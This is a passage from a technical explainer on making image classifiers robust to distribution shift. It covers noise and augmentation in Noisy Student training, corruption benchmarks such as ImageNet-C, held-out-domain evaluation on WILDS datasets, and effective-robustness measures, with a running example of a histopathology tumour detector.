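- RandAugment applied two random operations to each image at magnitude 27, a setting on its own scale rather than a percentage.

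They then removed the noise in stages to measure its effect, using EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student with all noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No image alterations on unlabelled images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
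| No noise at all on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| All noise, and a noisy teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With 130 million unlabelled images, Noisy Student gained 1.1 points over training on human labels alone. Removing the noise on the unlabelled images reduced that gain to 0.3 points. With 1.3 million images, removing it eliminated the gain entirely. The two experiments differed in augmentation as well as the amount of data, since the smaller one used only random shifts and flips while the larger one used RandAugment.

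Xie and colleagues found no sign in the training loss that the student memorised the pseudo-labels with 130 million images, which is evidence against the idea that noise helps only by preventing memorisation. They suggest that the remaining 0.3 points come from the randomness of training on small batches, which is a mild form of noise. The last row supports their decision to switch off the teacher's noise, since the student scored 0.7 points lower with a noisy teacher.

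The labelled images kept their noise throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding noise to the pseudo-labelled ones. It doesn't test whether that noise helps on an unseen domain.

### Why small noise smooths a model

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows how small input noise changes the training loss. Tikhonov regularisation adds to the loss a penalty that favours smooth functions. The derivation below is for a network f with one output and the squared error (f(x) − y)².

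Let ξ be the noise added to the input x. Each component ξ_i has mean zero and variance s², and different components are uncorrelated. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i ξ_i ∂f/∂x_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j ξ_i ξ_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j.

The next step is to subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ_i average to zero. The product ξ_i ξ_j averages to s² if i = j and to zero otherwise. Up to terms of order s², this leaves

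(f(x) − y)² + s² Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² + s² (f(x) − y) Σ_i ∂²f/∂x_i².

The last term becomes negligible at the minimum of the loss. Without noise, the output that minimises squared error at a given x is the average label there. Small noise moves the best output away from that average only by an amount of order s². The difference f(x) − y therefore averages to order s², and the whole term, which has its own factor s², to order s⁴. What remains is

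average loss with noise ≈ average of (f(x) − y)² + s² · average of ‖∇f(x)‖².

Here ∇f(x) is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the input. Training with small noise is thus nearly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on steepness. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the penalty.

Bishop obtained a similar result for the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, if the network computes a score a and a logistic function turns it into a probability f, the penalty is proportional to f(1 − f)‖∇a‖². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% certain. Small noise therefore smooths the score mainly near the boundary between the classes and has little effect where the model is confident, even if it is wrong.

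### Why the result gives no guarantee for large shifts

The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average label at every input. In pseudo-labelling, that average comes from the teacher, so noise smooths the student around the teacher's labels whether they are right or wrong.

The penalty also applies only at the training inputs. A new hospital's patches may lie far from all of them, where training did not limit the gradient.

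Even close to the training data, pixel noise poorly approximates a change that affects the whole image. A Camelyon17-wilds patch has 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each, or 27,648 numbers. Independent noise of standard deviation s typically changes the output by about s‖∇f‖, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If a new scanner raises every value by s, the effects may not cancel, and the output can change by up to √27,648 ≈ 166 times as much.

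Smoothness doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features either. Suppose, in a simplified detector, that x₁ measures the tissue and x₂ measures ink, and that both equal the label in the training data. The model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. With equal noise on both features, the penalty is s²(w₁² + w₂²), and the perfectly fitting model with the smallest penalty has both weights equal to ½. Equal noise would therefore push a model that relied only on tissue to use the ink as well. If the team adds noise to the ink alone, the penalty is s²w₂², and the best model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it uses only the tissue. Noise is most useful when it disturbs only the features that will change at the new site.

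### Noise helps most against disturbances that resemble it

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial corruptions. They trained one network with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They trained another with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, but removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test contained the same changes. The table gives accuracy for some of the corruptions.

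| Test images | Flips and crops only | With Gaussian noise | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Adding Gaussian noise during training raised average accuracy by more than five points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 points under changed contrast. A team building a camera system for cars could choose this noise for its better average and make the car less safe in fog.

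Yin and colleagues explain the pattern through spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. The network learns to rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast changes alter.

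Training with noise that matches the frequencies of a disturbance does not necessarily protect against it. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with random noise that had the same average frequency content as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, against 74.3% for the network trained without that noise. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the way such noise damages the natural statistics of images. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry most of the information in a photograph.

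Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured resemblance differently. They described each alteration by the average change it caused in a trained network's internal features. To compare a training scheme with a test corruption, they sampled 100,000 alterations from the scheme and measured the distance from the corruption's average description to that of the nearest sample. They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6, so closer training noise usually went with fewer errors, though brightness was an exception.

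A resemblance between training alterations and test corruptions can be hard to spot from their names. In one experiment, networks trained with geometric alterations did much better on motion blur than a network trained without them, although no training image had motion blur. The program overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur. Colour alterations did not bring a similar gain.

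Only a small share of the training images needs to resemble the disturbance. Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in different proportions, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adding Gaussian noise to 5% of the training images substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images. A team can therefore include many kinds of alteration without using each one often.

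This dependence on resemblance can make a method look more robust than it is. ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Mintun and colleagues created ten new corruptions that were far from those 15 in the feature space they used, but about as hard for a network with standard training. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points lower each method's error was than that of a comparison network.

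| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Noisy Student, EfficientNet-B0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Mintun and colleagues think broad mixtures of augmentations do better because they are more likely to include one similar to a new corruption.

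They group Noisy Student with methods that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and they see no consistent loss in that group. Noisy Student's error barely changed on the new corruptions, from 52.1% to 52.2%. But the ordinary EfficientNet-B0's error fell from 55.7% to 53.4%, so Noisy Student's advantage shrank by two thirds. This compares only two published networks and is not a controlled experiment. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their noise overlaps slightly with the test, since RandAugment changes brightness, contrast and sharpness, and say that this might have improved their ImageNet-C results.

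*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern for noise inside the network. It fitted the correlations of that noise to particular image changes and tested whether the benefit carried over to other changes. When the noise was fitted to rotation, motion blur, perspective changes or random obstruction, the benefit was highly specific to that change. The benefit carried over somewhat among changes that add noise or alter brightness, most of all between Gaussian and impulse noise.

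*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added wave patterns of many frequencies to AugMix to cover the whole frequency range. The resulting network was much less sensitive to disturbances at all frequencies. But the test disturbances were wave patterns too, so the result may partly reflect the resemblance that Mintun and colleagues warn about.

### Noise that changes the correct label

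An alteration helps only if the label remains correct afterwards. In the WILDS wheat dataset, the labels are boxes around the heads of wheat in a photograph. Cropping a photograph may cut out some heads, and unless the program also removes their boxes, the student learns to predict wheat where there is none.

Camelyon17-wilds has a less obvious version of this problem, because a patch's label depends only on whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. A sideways shift of 32 pixels replaces that whole area with neighbouring tissue, and even a smaller shift can change the correct label. Keeping the old label trains the student to raise false alarms when the shift has moved all the tumour out of the centre, and to miss tumours when it has moved tumour into the centre of a patch labelled normal. Flips and quarter turns are safe because they keep the central square in place.

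For pseudo-labels, a team can avoid much of this problem by shifting the image before the teacher labels it. The student then receives the shifted image with further changes, such as to its colours. Human labels need more care because the program must update them whenever a change moves or removes the labelled object.

Colour changes can be just as harmful in other applications. A large hue shift does not affect whether a photograph shows a car, but it can turn a red traffic light green. Whether an alteration is safe depends on the task, so a list of alterations that works for ImageNet may be wrong for a driving system.

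### Strength and form of the noise

Noise of a suitable kind can still be too strong. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* compared Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The strongest noise gave a higher loss on noisy test images and harmed results on clean ones, especially when many training images contained it. Standard deviations of 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance. These values come from small photographs tested with the same kind of noise used in training, so they are a poor guide for tissue slides.

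*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) analyses the trade-off by deriving an upper bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on training data and on new data. Stronger augmentation lowers one part of the bound by reducing how much the model can depend on individual training examples, but raises another by moving the training data further from the test distribution. The analysis assumes that the test data resemble the original training data. At an unseen hospital, stronger colour changes might bring the training images closer to the test images, so the best strength could be higher. Calculating it from the theory would require a description of the new hospital.

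Badly chosen augmentation can greatly reduce accuracy under a real change of domain. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tested five augmentation methods on OfficeHome, a benchmark for recognising objects across photographs and stylised images. Ordinary training reached 68.2% accuracy. One method improved this by 0.3 points, and the other four reduced it by 0.8 to 23.5 points.

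The form of model noise can matter as much as its strength. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) added noise to late layers of a network and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on seven ImageNet-C corruptions. The error was 0.105 without noise and almost the same with Gaussian noise correlated between neighbouring units. Multiplying the units by correlated positive random factors with an average of one reduced it to 0.056. Better calibration should make confident errors rarer, which matters for silent failures. The comparison with dropout is less informative because dropout ran at its standard rate, which was not matched to the strength of the other noise.

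### Choosing and testing noise for a new site

A team can turn these findings into a procedure:

1. List the differences it expects at new sites, such as stain, focus and image compression. Leave out any that would change the correct label.
2. Measure how much the training sites already differ in each respect.
3. Choose alterations that imitate these differences, and add a few unrelated ones in case the list is incomplete.
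4. Ask experts to label a sample of altered images without showing them the original labels.
5. Divide the alterations into families, and keep at least one family for tuning and another for the final test.
6. Train students at several strengths, including zero, and compare their errors separately for each family and each class.

The measurements in step 2 tend to understate the range the team needs. Suppose the average redness of patches, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.52, 0.58 and 0.67 at three hospitals. A team with data from only the first two might shift redness by up to 0.06, the difference between them. That would take patches from the second hospital to 0.64, still below the third hospital's 0.67. The team can see how far the range should extend beyond the observed values by leaving out each training hospital in turn.

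Default settings are a convenient starting point, but they don't describe the noise at any particular site. *Noise Injection* (2025), a study of small image datasets, took its noise parameters from common image-processing libraries. It specified Gaussian noise by a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Anyone copying published settings should check which of the two their program takes, since entering 0.01 as a standard deviation would make the noise ten times weaker.

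The check in step 4 needs enough images from each class. If experts find no changed labels among 300 altered tumour patches, the true rate is probably below about 1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If they find none among only 30 patches, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few training alterations similar to the test corruptions lowered the error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. They also recommend tuning on corruptions that don't resemble the test corruptions, and they warn that ImageNet-C's extra validation corruptions are too similar to its test corruptions for this purpose.

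Results from Yin and colleagues show why corruptions must be divided by family. They trained networks on all corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out, at the same severity. Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. On impulse noise it rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, but other kinds of pixel noise were still in the training set. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy under changed brightness fell from 94.9% to 94.1%. A team that leaves out impulse noise but trains on shot noise is testing the student on a corruption similar to one it was trained on.

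For the tumour detector, the team might train with colour shifts, flips and quarter turns, tune the strength of this noise on blurred patches, and keep compression artefacts for the final test. It should reject a setting that makes the student miss more tumours under any kind of disturbance, even if average accuracy improves. If the team later adds compression artefacts to the training noise, it will need a different kind of disturbance for its next test.

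## Building an out-of-distribution test and reading its scores

Once a team has trained its student, it has to find out how well the student works at an unseen hospital. A good score is misleading if information about that hospital influenced development, or if one training run happened to go well. The following steps reduce these risks:

1. Describe the shift that the test should measure, such as a change of staining laboratory.
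2. Keep whole domains out of training instead of a random sample of images.
3. Choose the noise, the confidence threshold and the stopping point without using results from the test domain.
4. Train the model several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its initial weights and the order of its training data.
5. Report the score for every domain or patient group, including the worst.

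### Holding out whole domains

Suppose a team pools patches from two hospitals and sets aside a random tenth for testing. Hospital A supplied 900 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, and hospital B supplied the reverse. A model that recognises only the hospital's equipment will score about 90%, because the link between hospital and label is the same in the test as in training. At a third hospital, the equipment no longer helps predict the label, and on balanced data the model may do no better than chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this risk for Camelyon17 images from two hospitals and warns that developers might easily overlook it.

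Holding out patients instead of whole hospitals is enough only if the team wants to know how the student handles new patients at a familiar hospital.

### Choosing settings without the test domain

Developers also leak information when they use results from the test domain to choose settings. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that each have a true average accuracy of 75% at the test hospital, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 results will be about 82% on average. If the team reports that figure, it overstates the accuracy by about seven points.

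*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, offers three ways to do so. Developers can test on held-out images from the training domains, or leave out each training domain in turn and test on that. They can also use labelled images from the test domain, but the score then shows what a method could reach with information a real user would lack.

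Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best published results on all seven. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) tried to choose among a network's checkpoints using only its internal features for ID images. On CIFAR-10, their measure of how tangled each class is had a rank correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy. The length of the feature vectors, a far simpler measure, reached −0.91, so it is unclear how much the more complicated one adds. Both measures may partly reflect how long the network had trained.

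### Random seeds and related images

A single training run can give a misleading out-of-distribution score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on Camelyon17-wilds, and those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the test hospital. The variation remained high when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it significantly but did not eliminate it.

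If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of three runs is about ±12 points. With ten runs it is about ±3.6 points. Three runs per method therefore can't establish that one method beats another by five points.

The rule for ending training can add to this variation. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, stopped each run when validation accuracy had not improved for 25 epochs. Three runs that differed only in their seed stopped at epochs 145, 220 and 290, and their ID accuracy differed by up to 5.6 points. Accuracy was still rising slowly, so random fluctuations largely determined when each run stopped.

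A large test set can also make a score look more precise than it is. If the 85,054 test patches in Camelyon17-wilds were independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% would be about ±0.3 points. But the patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues suspect that this similarity explains some of the variation in accuracy. When they imitated it on CIFAR-10, similar test images increased the variation far more than similar training images did. A team should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole slides, not patches. Even then, the interval covers only one hospital and doesn't show how much hospitals differ.

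### Reporting the worst group

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls for one group. WILDS therefore scores models on FMoW-wilds, its satellite-image dataset, by their accuracy in the region where they do worst. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, so the test combines a change over time with a comparison between regions.

A worst-group score is reliable only if every group has enough images. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of five regions, and the test has 100 images per region. The measured scores will differ by chance alone, and the lowest of the five will be about 75% on average. Teams should report the number of images and a confidence interval for each group alongside the lowest score.

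### Artificial corruptions

Artificial corruptions let a team measure how one known disturbance affects a model at several strengths, without new labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two such tests, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 corruptions at five severities. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error compares the model f with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

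CE(c) = Σ_s E_f(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90%. The sums are 165 and 375, so the corruption error for fog is 165/375, or 44%.

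Part of that advantage may come from better recognition of clean images. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error from every term before dividing. If the clean errors are 15% for the model and 45% for AlexNet, the sums become 90 and 150, and the result is 60%.

ImageNet-P tests whether predictions are stable. It contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, with ten kinds of change such as rotation and brightness. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability for a change p is

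FP(p) = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_{j≥2} 1[f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})],

where x_j is frame j of sequence i. For noise, the program compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. The flip rate is FR(p) = FP_f(p)/FP_AlexNet(p), and the mean flip rate (mFR) is its average over the ten changes. A model that changes its answer 3 times in 30 comparisons has a flip probability of 10%. If AlexNet's is 20%, the flip rate is 50%.

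The mean flip rate does not measure correctness, so it should be used only alongside an accuracy score. A camera system that misses a pedestrian in every frame has a flip rate of zero.

Good results on artificially corrupted images are weak evidence that a model will do well on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They measured how far each model's accuracy under each condition exceeded the accuracy predicted from its ordinary ImageNet score. Among models with special training or extra data, the excess on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.24 with the excess on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs. Some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but training on them did not make models substantially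 more robust to new datasets.

### Natural shifts from ImageNet

Natural tests use unmodified images. The most common ones for ImageNet models measure quite different things.

| Test | Images | What a score can show |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected under the original ImageNet procedure | Whether accuracy survives small differences in collection |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 network misclassified | Accuracy on images that one particular network found hard |
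| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | Recognition of objects in unfamiliar styles |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings of ImageNet classes | Recognition with little colour or texture |

When a test covers only 200 classes, the ID score should use the same 200, because choosing among fewer classes is easier. Taori and colleagues matched the classes this way and preferred test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly. People perform about equally well on ImageNet-V2 and the original test, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the models' lower scores on ImageNet-V2.

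ImageNet-A scores need careful interpretation because the dataset contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The gain is this large partly because a different network will not make all of ResNet-50's mistakes. It therefore does not show that later models adapt eight times as well to new kinds of photograph.

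A method can also help on one natural test and not on another. DeepAugment distorts training images with other neural networks. Combined with AugMix, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 11.2 points more than expected. But Taori and colleagues found that most robustness methods gave little or no such benefit on photographs collected in a new way.

Nearby video frames are a useful addition to tests for driving or robotics. Taori and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it was right on every frame in a set of about 20 similar ones. Unlike the flip rate, this measure penalises a model that is consistently wrong.

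### Tests from real applications

Sagawa and colleagues divide the domains in WILDS into four types.

| Domain | Use of labelled data | Use of unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training | Training, where available |
| Extra | None available | Training, where available |
| Validation | Choosing settings | Training, where available |
| Target | Final test | Training, where available |

In the wheat dataset, a domain is a set of photographs from one place and time. The dataset includes unlabelled photographs from 18 source, 53 extra, 11 validation and 18 target domains. A team that wants a score for unseen domains can use the 48,442 unlabelled photographs from the source and extra domains, but it must leave out the 8,997 from the target domains.

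It should leave out the 2,000 from the validation domains as well. Otherwise the student will have adapted to those domains before the team uses them to choose settings. Settings that work best after adaptation may not work best on domains the student has never seen.

Tests like these are closer to actual use than artificial corruptions, but they make it harder to find the cause of a failure. The test hospital in Camelyon17-wilds differs from the training hospitals in both staining and imaging. To estimate how much the stain contributes to the student's errors, a team could recolour slides from a training hospital to match the new stain and test the student on those too.

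### When training data come from the web

Many developers start from a model pretrained on a large general dataset, which may contain the domain the test is supposed to keep unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation doesn't explicitly address pretrained weights.

Pretraining data can overlap with a test in two ways. The data may contain copies of the test images. The ImageNet-A photographs, for instance, came from Flickr and other websites, where collectors of training data may have found them too. The data may also contain other images from the same domain, a problem that removing copies does not solve. A large sample of the web almost certainly includes drawings of dogs and chairs, so a model trained on it has seen sketches even if it has never seen those in ImageNet-Sketch.

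Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, found three models that kept at least 90% of their ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts. Each was trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images paired with text. One of them, a large version of CLIP, kept 93.8% of its accuracy on natural shifts but only 67.6% on artificial ones. This may be because the web contains many sketches and cartoons but few images with the test's artificial corruptions. Feuer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some of the artificial test images are hard even for people. Many such models were trained on private datasets, so it is difficult to check whether the training data overlaps with the test images.

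The same doubt applies to Noisy Student. Its unlabelled images came from Google's JFT collection, which outsiders can't search for drawings or copies of test images.

Pretraining does not always change the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining changed this relation on wildlife photographs, but on satellite images it raised both accuracies in the same proportion as other improvements did. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may have prepared the models for new wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, which are all taken from above.

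A team should list its pretraining data along with its own training data. For a stricter test, it can use unpublished slides, or images made after the pretraining data were collected. Overlap between the pretraining and test data may be harmless in practice if the model relies on broad web data and its future inputs will also resemble web images. But a score from a test with such overlap does not support a claim about hospitals whose slides never appear online.

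### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often compare models by plotting ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. On many datasets the points fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues examined this pattern in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

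| Training data and shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a new set of similar photographs | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs in artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
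| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, longer training, different settings and larger samples of the same training data moved models along the line but not above it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* draws on similar results from fresh test sets, where scores fell but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. It adds that the ranking may not hold under other changes.

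The lines are straighter after a transformation that stretches the ends of each axis. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of a standard normal variable. A simple example shows why it works. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input be μy plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, and its accuracy is

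acc_ID = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length one. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example, an ID accuracy of 80% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 72.2%, and 95% corresponds to 87.5%.

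The formula also shows when models should deviate from the line. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, the last term can be positive and put a model above the line. If the shift reverses a feature that some classifiers rely on, such as ink on a slide, the last term is negative for those classifiers and largest in magnitude for the ones that rely on the ink most.

### Effective robustness

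Because better models usually do better on both tests, a higher OOD score does not prove that a method makes models more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with the line. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy x. They fit the line on logit-scaled axes, with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), using only models trained without a robustness method.

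Suppose the fitted line for some shift is logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 1.0. A team's original model has an ID accuracy of 80% and an OOD accuracy of 56.2%, exactly on the line. After training with pseudo-labels and noise, the student reaches 85% ID and 66% OOD. The calculation for the student is:

1. The logit of 0.85 is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.735.
2. The line gives 0.9 × 1.735 − 1.0 ≈ 0.561.
3. Converting back, 1/(1 + e^(−0.561)) ≈ 63.7%.
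4. The student's effective robustness is 66.0 − 63.7 = 2.3 points.

Out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 9.8 points. An ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have gained 7.5 points, so only the other 2.3 are evidence of additional robustness, though users in the new domain benefit from the full 9.8.

The 2.3 points also need an error estimate. One of the video tests that Taori and colleagues used has 1,109 images. At 66% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±2.8 points, not counting any uncertainty about the line. With 10,000 independent images, it would be about ±0.9.

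A method can have positive effective robustness even if it lowers the model's accuracy under the shift. On that video test, models trained against adversarial examples (images deliberately altered to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy under the shift by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f), where f′ is the model with the method and f is the model without it. They consider a method useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

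When researchers study many models at once, they can also control for ID accuracy with a partial correlation, which removes the part of each variable that ID accuracy predicts and then correlates what is left. *CNS-Bench* (2025) used this method to test whether larger networks are more robust. The larger networks had higher OOD accuracy, but in one family of models the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, so their better ID accuracy explained the advantage, not their size. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same method to language models to test whether success on one OOD test goes with success on another.

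### The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy

Some authors divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy instead. Feuer and colleagues count a model as robust if it keeps at least 90% of its ID accuracy and is also accurate on ImageNet. Ponnock calls the same ratio effective robustness and notes that this differs from the earlier definition. The table adds an invented larger network to the example above.

| Model | ID | OOD | Line predicts | Effective robustness | OOD/ID |
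|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Student | 85.0% | 66.0% | 63.7% | +2.3 | 0.78 |
| Larger network | 95.0% | 82.0% | 83.9% | −1.9 | 0.86 |

The larger network has the best ratio but the worst effective robustness. On this line the ratio rises with ID accuracy, so a model can improve its ratio without any gain in effective robustness.

The two measures also disagree in practice. In Ponnock's experiments, a student learned to copy the attention maps of a pretrained network, which describe how the network combines information from different parts of an image. Across 15 runs, the ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978), but the trend in distance from the line was negative. The two measures rank models in the same order when their ID accuracy is equal, so comparing saved states at equal ID accuracy avoids the conflict. Otherwise, readers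 need both ID and OOD accuracy to know what a "more robust" model has achieved.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Effective robustness has no clear meaning if standard models do not fall along a line when their OOD accuracy is plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. They do not on Camelyon17-wilds, even with ImageNet pretraining, which did not strengthen the correlation. A team with a tumour detector should compare OOD accuracy over many runs instead of subtracting a prediction from a poorly fitting line.

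Even artificial noise that seems simple can weaken the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This agrees with their theory, which predicts a linear relation if the shift rescales the data's variation equally in every direction.

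*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels can make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative when the data also contain nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. A plausible mechanism is that a flexible model uses these features to memorise wrongly labelled examples, then makes errors when the features change. Pseudo-labels contain errors too, so a line fitted to models trained on clean labels may not hold for students.

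ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in artificial colours, is designed to reverse the relation between colour and label in the test domain. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the creators flip a quarter of the labels at random (*Deceptive Risk Minimization*, 2025). A model that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be at most 75% accurate. In a common version, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The table gives the accuracy of two ideal models, assuming equal numbers of images from each training domain.

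| Feature used | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 10% |

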